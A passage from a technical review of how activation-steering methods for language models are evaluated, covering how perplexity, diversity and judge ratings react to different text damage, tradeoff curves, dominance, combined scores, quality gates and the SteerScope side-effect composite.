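The steering methods also differed. Izawa and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector, while Auto Steer changed several features at once. To separate the effect of the method from that of the format, someone would have to ask the same steered model the same questions in both formats and count missing answers separately. Until then, the answer format is only a likely explanation for much of the difference. Either way, a stable MMLU score is poor evidence that a steered model can still write well.

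### Mild steering toward values

Measures conflict less when the steering is mild. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* steers answers to climate questions toward one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or fairness to future generations. The steering shifts the activation by about 15% of its size. A correction then reduces how much steering toward one value also strengthens the others.

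This correction seems to reduce quality only slightly, if at all, on both measures. Judged fluency stayed essentially the same. Mean perplexity rose by a small amount, equivalent to about 0.05 nats per token, compared with a total increase of about 0.14 over unsteered text.

Perplexity and fluency scores agree here, but they may not under stronger steering. The small rise in perplexity also isn't necessarily damage, since more specific advice can be harder to predict. When a user asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, uncorrected steering toward accuracy produced a fluent reply about cost savings and property values. The corrected reply was also fluent but more specific, telling the user to inspect the attic, take photographs and measure the insulation's rated resistance to heat.

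The correction mainly reduced emphasis on values other than the intended one, a change that neither quality measure is designed to detect. The researchers had a judge compare each steered reply with an unsteered one and choose which put more emphasis on a given value. Without the correction, the steered reply won 55.2% of comparisons on the intended value and 49.4% on the other values. With it, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The researchers compared replies in pairs because scoring them one at a time was too imprecise to detect these shifts.

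### Which measures react to which damage

The final table combines these results with the evidence from earlier sections. It compares steered outputs with good unsteered text. The perplexity entries are for an outside model that does not see the prompt, and the type-token ratio is calculated separately for each output. The two rating columns cover both people and judge models, because the question they answer matters more here than who answers it. "Coherence or relevance" means whichever of the two the damage affects.

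(E) marks a reaction that an experiment or a scored example supports for people, judges or the measure concerned. (R) marks a reaction inferred only from how the measure works. Even a reaction marked (E) may not always occur. For example, perplexity can rise in partly looped text if the rest of the text is unusual enough.

Using two measures together can narrow down the type of damage. If perplexity and type-token ratio both fall, the text is probably stuck in a loop. If perplexity rises while the ratio stays the same or rises, the text could be scrambled, cut short or just ornate, so someone has to read it or have a judge score it. The last row describes undamaged text, to show which measures could wrongly flag it as damaged.

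| What happened to the text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Fluency rating | Coherence or relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exact loop | Falls (E) | Falls (E) | Falls (E) | Falls (E) |
| Scrambled words | Rises (E) | Little change (R) | Falls (E) | Falls (R) |
| Early stop in mid-sentence | Rises (E) | Rises (R) | Little change if the rubric ignores completeness (R) | Falls if the missing part matters (R) |
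| Fluent drift to another topic | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Falls (E) |
| Grammatical sentences that make no sense together | Little change or a rise (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (E) | Falls (E) |
| Invented facts in clear prose | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Falls only if the rubric covers accuracy (R) |
| Wrong answer after written reasoning | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Tends to fall (E) |
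| Emphasis on values nobody requested | Little change (E) | Little change (R) | Little change (E) | Little change (R) |
| Same fluent reply to every prompt | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Relevance falls (R) |
| Ornate but sound prose | Rises (E) | Rises (E) | Little change (E) | Little change (R) |

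## How the choice of measure changes the tradeoff curve

Looping text gets a good perplexity but a bad fluency score, and ornate prose can get the reverse. Researchers who score the same steered outputs with different measures can therefore get tradeoff curves that favour different methods. Even with the same measure, the ranking can depend on how they combine it with the target score or where they set a minimum quality threshold.

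### Building the curve

To draw a curve for one steering method, researchers fix the prompts, the token limit and the sampling settings, then generate replies at several strengths, including zero. They score every reply for the trait and for quality, plot the two averages at each strength as one point, and join the points in order of strength. The order matters because a curve can bend back, as it did for the humorous answers about recycling.

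The graph also needs two baselines. The model at steering strength zero shows how good the text was before steering. An unsteered model instructed to show the trait shows how much the trait itself worsens the score on the chosen measure. This second baseline has no steering strength to vary, so it appears as a single point.

Comparing two methods at the same strength is rarely meaningful, because methods measure strength in different units. Yang and colleagues tested one method at strengths from 0.2 to 5 and another from 1 to 200. The useful comparisons are at equal target score or equal quality. Testing only a few strengths can also miss a method's best setting. In that study, most adjustable methods had 14 settings, but one had only five.

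Researchers who study several traits can use one steering strength for all of them or the best strength for each. This choice reversed the ranking of two methods in tests by Xenos and colleagues on seven emotions. PCA, which steers along the directions in which examples of a trait vary most, did worse than a difference-of-means vector (CAA) when all emotions shared one strength, but better when each emotion had its own best strength.

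Every point on the curve is an estimate, and a bootstrap measures how uncertain it is. In a study with 100 prompts, a program draws 100 of them at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out, and recalculates the curve. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values at each strength form the interval. Using the same draw for every strength makes the estimated differences between strengths more precise. For example, average quality might be 80 ± 5 at one strength and 76 ± 5 at the next. These intervals overlap, but if nearly every prompt loses about four points, the interval for the difference could be 4 ± 1.

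Yang and colleagues resampled concepts instead of prompts, using 5,000 draws. This suits their data because the ten replies for a concept usually depend on the same steering vector and share its flaws. Their intervals account only for variation from the choice of concepts. Retraining the vectors, generating new replies or rescoring the existing ones with the judge would add more variation.

### When one method dominates another

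One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Izawa and colleagues print a humorous answer at strength 1.5 with a trait score of 86.9 and a coherence score of 10.7. Their answer at strength zero scores 87.9 and 78.3, so it dominates the first. Method A dominates method B if, for every setting of B, some setting of A dominates it. If the two curves cross, neither method dominates.

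You can tell whether one method dominates another without deciding how many points of quality a stronger trait is worth, but the result depends on how you measure quality. Suppose methods P and Q reach the same target score, but many of P's replies loop, while Q's are ornate. Which method dominates then depends on which of these faults the quality measure penalizes more.

| Method | Perplexity | Judged fluency (0–2) |
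|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0.6 |
| Q | 18 | 1.8 |

Method P dominates method Q if lower perplexity counts as better quality, but the order reverses if the quality axis shows the judge's scores. If a comparison included both measures, neither method would dominate. That result would describe the conflict accurately but wouldn't help anyone choose between the methods. Reading a few of P's replies would help with that choice.

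### Rescaling an axis

Replacing perplexity with its logarithm changes the spacing between values but keeps their order. Dominance stays the same because it depends only on order, but averages and areas can change because they also depend on the spacing.

The way perplexity is averaged can change which method looks better. Suppose methods X and Y are each run at two settings, which give target scores of 50 and 80. X's perplexities are 10 and 40, and Y's are 20 and 24. X has lower perplexity at the lower target score and Y at the higher one, so neither dominates. Mean perplexity is 25 for X and 22 for Y, which favours Y. Averaging the log perplexities and exponentiating the result gives 20.0 for X and 21.9 for Y, which favours X.

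A transformation that changes the order of the methods' scores can change whether one method dominates another. If ordinary prose has a perplexity of 15, a researcher might score each method by its distance from 15. P is then 10 away and Q is 3 away, so Q dominates P on this measure as well.

Some papers summarize a curve by the area under it, which also depends on the highest steering strength tested. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) test whether a vector built from text can steer images, and vice versa. They plot how often a judge detects the trait against steering strength, and scale the area so that 1 means detection in every output at every strength. Each vector has its own range of strengths, which ends just past the point where outputs break down.

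If a judge detects a trait in 80% of outputs over the half of the strength range where text is usable, and in 20% over the half where it is broken, the area under the detection curve is 0.5. Ending the range where the text breaks would raise the area to 0.8. When Zeng and colleagues steered text, trait detection peaked at 0.4 of the strength range, where fluency was still about three quarters of its unsteered level. More than half of the range therefore lay beyond the most effective strength. The area does not measure output quality, but they report it separately.

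### Combining the scores into one number

Choosing a single best setting requires a rule for trading the trait against quality. AxBench uses the harmonic mean of a reply's scores for concept (C), relevance (I, for instruction) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three component scores is 0. When C and I are both 2, lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces the overall score from 2 to 1.5, and lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the overall score from 1.5 to 0. Complete collapse therefore lowers the overall score much more than awkward writing does.

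The harmonic mean also separates sets of outputs that have the same average fluency, but only if researchers calculate it for each reply before averaging, as Yang and colleagues do. Suppose that concept and relevance are 2 throughout. If every reply has a fluency of 1, the average overall score is 1.5. If half of the replies have a fluency of 2 and half have 0, mean fluency is still 1, but the average overall score is 1.0. Averaging each of the three scores across replies before taking the harmonic mean would give 1.5 for both sets.

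However, the rule gives 0 both to gibberish and to an otherwise perfect reply that omits the concept. One method might leave half of the replies unsteered and steer the rest perfectly. Another might put the concept in every reply but turn half of them into gibberish. Both would average 1.0, though most users would probably prefer the first.

Robertson and colleagues search for the setting with the highest simple average of concept and coherence scores, to penalize settings that express the concept in degenerate text. But with this average, a one-point gain in concept always offsets a one-point loss in coherence, even when the text is already hard to read. This table compares the average with two other rules for four invented replies.

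| Reply | Trait | Coherence | Average | Harmonic mean | Product ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no trait | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoherent, full trait | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong trait, confused text | 95 | 45 | 70 | 61.1 | 42.8 |
| Moderate trait, clearer text | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

The average gives incoherent text half the maximum score if it fully shows the trait. It also scores the confused reply higher than the clearer one, while the other two rules do the reverse. The difference is also large for real steered outputs. At strength 2, the humorous answer about recycling had a trait score of 68.8 and a coherence score of 2.2, which gives an average of 35.5 but a harmonic mean of about 4.3.

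Robertson and colleagues originally included relevance as a third score. They dropped it because it was highly correlated with coherence at the settings their search selected and added cost without changing the ranking of settings. Their coherence prompt includes the question, so it probably captures some relevance problems that a fluency judge would miss if it isn't given the question.

A combined score can also hide what a method gained and lost. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a method called A-PSR to imitate how a prompt changes a model's activations, with a different strength for each token. A-PSR's overall AxBench score was higher than prompting's on both Gemma models tested, at 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. It scored higher because its replies expressed the target concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were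 also noticeably less relevant to the question than replies from prompting.

### Quality gates

Xenos and colleagues require a minimum score of 85 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance. Setting minimum scores like these avoids trading one score for another.

How strict a gate of 85 is depends on the judge. The unsteered replies they print typically score 95 for fluency, so their gate is about ten points below normal text. Judges can be stricter than people, as in the CCS study, and if a judge gave normal text an 84, the gate would reject even the unsteered model's replies. A gate set relative to a baseline, such as the 90% rule that Herbster and colleagues use, adjusts for how strictly the judge scores.

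A fixed gate can also be too strict for some traits. Robertson and colleagues measured the coherence of text from a Gemma model that was instructed, but not steered, to show each of 20 concepts. Average coherence was 91.7 for a professional tone but only 48.4 for self-deprecation and 45.5 for apathy. A gate of 80 would have rejected 6 of the 20 concepts before any steering, and a gate of 85 would have rejected 11.

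A minimum average score can also let broken replies through. If 90% of a setting's replies score 94 and 10% score 5, the average is 85.1 and the setting passes.

Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the gate of 85 is arbitrary, and they selected settings again with other gates. The table gives results for five personality traits, including extraversion. Each figure is the percentage increase in trait score over the unsteered model, averaged across three models.

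| Method | Gate of 50 | Gate of 75 | Gate of 85 | Gate of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 37 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Linear-AcT | 26 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| PCA | 28 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| CAA | 24 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

CCS, the paper's own method, leads at gates up to 85 and falls to third at 90. PCA is second at a gate of 50, but Linear-AcT overtakes it by 75. Stricter gates favour Linear-AcT because its steering is milder and rarely damages the text enough to fail the gate.

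However, the averages in the last column don't all cover the same traits. At a gate of 90, Linear-AcT had no acceptable strength for one trait on the Gemma model, so its average covers only four traits, while CCS passed on all five. Leaving out a failed trait can raise a method's score. For example, a method that scores 80 on four traits and 30 on the fifth averages 70, but if the gate removes the fifth, the average rises to 80.

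For AxBench, Xenos and colleagues compared only the concepts that passed the gate for every method and model. Without a gate, CCS raised the overall score by 404% over the unsteered models, and Linear-AcT, the next best method, raised it by 198%. With a gate of 1.2 out of 2, all 50 concepts qualified, and the increases were 303% and 162%. Only 11 concepts qualified at 1.6, where CCS led PCA by just 91% to 87%, and none qualified at 1.7.

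CCS therefore led at every gate that left any concepts, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the gate. In Xenos and colleagues' own figures, the order of the other methods changed several times at the stricter gates, although they write that it never did. For example, another steering method, RepE, overtook CAA at 1.4, and PCA overtook Linear-AcT at 1.6 (87% against 74%).

### Comparing methods at a fixed coherence

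Researchers can compare target scores at the same quality instead of accepting everything above a quality threshold. For each method, Heyman and Vandeputte search for two steering strengths, one with coherence just above a chosen level and one just below, and interpolate between their target scores.

Suppose a steering method's replies score 84 for coherence and 60 on the target at one strength, and 76 and 72 at a stronger setting. Interpolating between these gives a target score of 66 at a coherence of 80. A judge that is four points stricter would score the coherence of the same replies at 80 and 72, which lowers the target score at a coherence of 80 from 66 to 60.

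A user could get the interpolated averages by using the weaker strength for a random half of the replies and the stronger one for the rest. A single strength between the two might do better or worse, especially if the text breaks down abruptly.

Heyman and Vandeputte report results at a coherence of 80 and at the coherence that prompting achieved. The table gives average trait scores on a Qwen model for the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. S-PSR steers one layer and A-PSR steers all of them. The trained vector makes replies written under a persona prompt more probable.

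| Method | Trait at coherence 80 | Trait at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| S-PSR | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| A-PSR | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | not reported | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the difference-of-means vector beats the trained vector by about 5 points, but at the coherence prompting achieves, it trails the trained vector by 17. The better choice therefore depends on how much confusion in the text a user will tolerate.

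Heyman and Vandeputte also write that S-PSR at a coherence of 80 has a higher trait score than prompting. This comparison is unfair to prompting, whose score of 71.6 was measured at a different coherence. That coherence is evidently higher than 80, because every steering method has a lower trait score there. At prompting's coherence, S-PSR scores 60.9, almost 11 points below prompting. A-PSR still scores higher than prompting at equal coherence, so its advantage on this model is more convincing.

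### SteerScope and its composite of side effects

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics for comparing steering methods. They used it to test 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. One metric measures the target concept and 11 measure side effects. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

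Yang and colleagues combine 11 side-effect metrics into a composite. Two are the judge's scores for fluency and relevance, and the other nine come from benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. For each metric, they calculate how much worse the steered model is than the unsteered one, then divide by the metric's range. The composite is the average of the 11 results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

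On both models, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a worse composite. At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. It still beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, so counting more side effects removed what had looked like a clear advantage. But prompting doesn't dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly. Someone who needs the concept expressed very strongly could reasonably accept the extra side effects.

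The composite alone is a weak measure of fluency. If steering turned every fluent reply into gibberish and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by only one eleventh, or 0.09. Five of the 11 metrics compare the probabilities the model gives to listed answers. The model writes nothing for these metrics, so a collapse in its writing may barely affect them. Gibberish might improve the score for resisting harmful requests, because a safety judge would probably not consider it harmful. The composite counts improvements as negative damage, so they can cancel out lost fluency.

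When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side-effect metric, the rankings showed mixed agreement on the smaller model and generally stronger agreement on the larger one. The rate of refusing harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most other metrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have done too poorly on some benchmarks for further damage to show.

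Fluency and relevance scores can lead to different conclusions even though the same judge assigns both. The next table shows score changes relative to the unsteered smaller Gemma model on English prompts, all on the 0-to-2 scale. FLAS uses a trained network to shift activations in several steps toward a concept described in words.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance |
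|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

With fluency as the quality measure, FLAS dominates the difference-of-means vector. With relevance, neither dominates, because FLAS expresses the concept more strongly but its outputs are less relevant to the question. The comparison between A-PSR and prompting also depends on the measure. A-PSR scores 0.36 points higher than prompting on concept. Its fluency is only 0.05 points lower, but its relevance is 0.37 points lower.

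Changing the language of the prompts can reverse which method loses less fluency, even when the measure stays the same. HyperSteer, which uses a network to generate a steering vector from a description, lost 0.16 points of fluency on English prompts, while S-PSR lost 0.38. Averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, HyperSteer lost 0.45 and S-PSR lost 0.34. S-PSR also had a smaller concept gain than HyperSteer in those four languages (0.66 against 0.80), so its smaller fluency loss there may be partly due to weaker steering.

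### What reweighting can test

The equal weights in SteerScope's composite are a choice, so Yang and colleagues tested a million random sets of weights for each of three patterns. For each set, they checked whether any other method both expressed the concept more strongly and had a better composite score than prompting.

| How the weights vary | Smaller model: none did | Larger model: none did |
|---|---|---|
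| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The conclusion therefore holds up well for people who care about many side effects. It is weaker for people who care about only a few, including those who care only about text quality, because another method beat prompting on both axes in about one in nine draws for the smaller model and one in thirteen for the larger.

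When fluency is the only measure of quality, prompting still does better in the published figures for English prompts on the smaller model. The five methods with a larger concept gain than prompting all lost more fluency. These figures cover only one chosen strength per method, so a method could still beat prompting at a different strength.

The test is also easier to pass than the percentages make it look. A method that expresses the concept more weakly than prompting does cannot dominate prompting under any weights, so only methods that express it more strongly could have changed the result.

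Reweighting changes how much the fluency score counts but not the score itself. SteerScope's language-quality score comes from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rates replies of up to 128 tokens on a three-point scale. If this judge scores one method's style too low, all million composite scores include that error. Detecting it requires another judge or human ratings.

### What a report should show

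Readers can check a ranking of methods only if the report gives a separate curve for each quality measure, with the unsteered and instructed baselines on every graph. A combined score can be useful for choosing a setting, but its component scores should appear beside it. If two methods' curves cross, the report should give the range of target scores in which each method is better, since the area under each curve doesn't show this.

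Papers should report the share of collapsed outputs alongside every average. Xenos and colleagues report a similar measure for their 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency. In the last three turns, CCS did better than prompting on this joint measure (80% compared with 71%) but worse on fluency alone, where 83% of its replies scored at least 1, compared with 100% for prompting. The other 17% of CCS replies scored 0 for fluency, which may bother a user more than a missing concept. Requiring a higher fluency score could also change which method does better on the joint measure, because a score of 1 allows noticeable errors.

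Researchers who add a second judge should have it score the same replies, and should use the same rule to select the best settings. Robertson and colleagues compared the best settings under three judges by multiplying the concept and coherence scores, but their main search averages the two, so the comparison doesn't directly show how often the judges would agree on the settings the search is designed to find.

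Results at a second cutoff show whether the ranking of methods depends on the cutoff. They should include the number of traits that pass for each method and a comparison limited to the traits that pass for every method. The report should also state how it treats a trait for which a method has no acceptable steering strength, since leaving that trait out makes the method look better than it is.

A short version of such a report could look like this for two invented methods, P and Q. Both methods have the same target score, and the second judge is stricter.

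| Result | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5 | 18 |
| Mean fluency, first judge | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean fluency, second judge | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Replies stuck in a loop | 70% | 0% |
| Passes a gate of 1.0 | Neither judge | Both judges |
| Passes a gate of 1.5 | Neither judge | First judge only |

Q passes a gate of 1.5 with one judge but not with the other. Both judges rate Q's writing above P's, but perplexity favours P because of the share of replies that loop.
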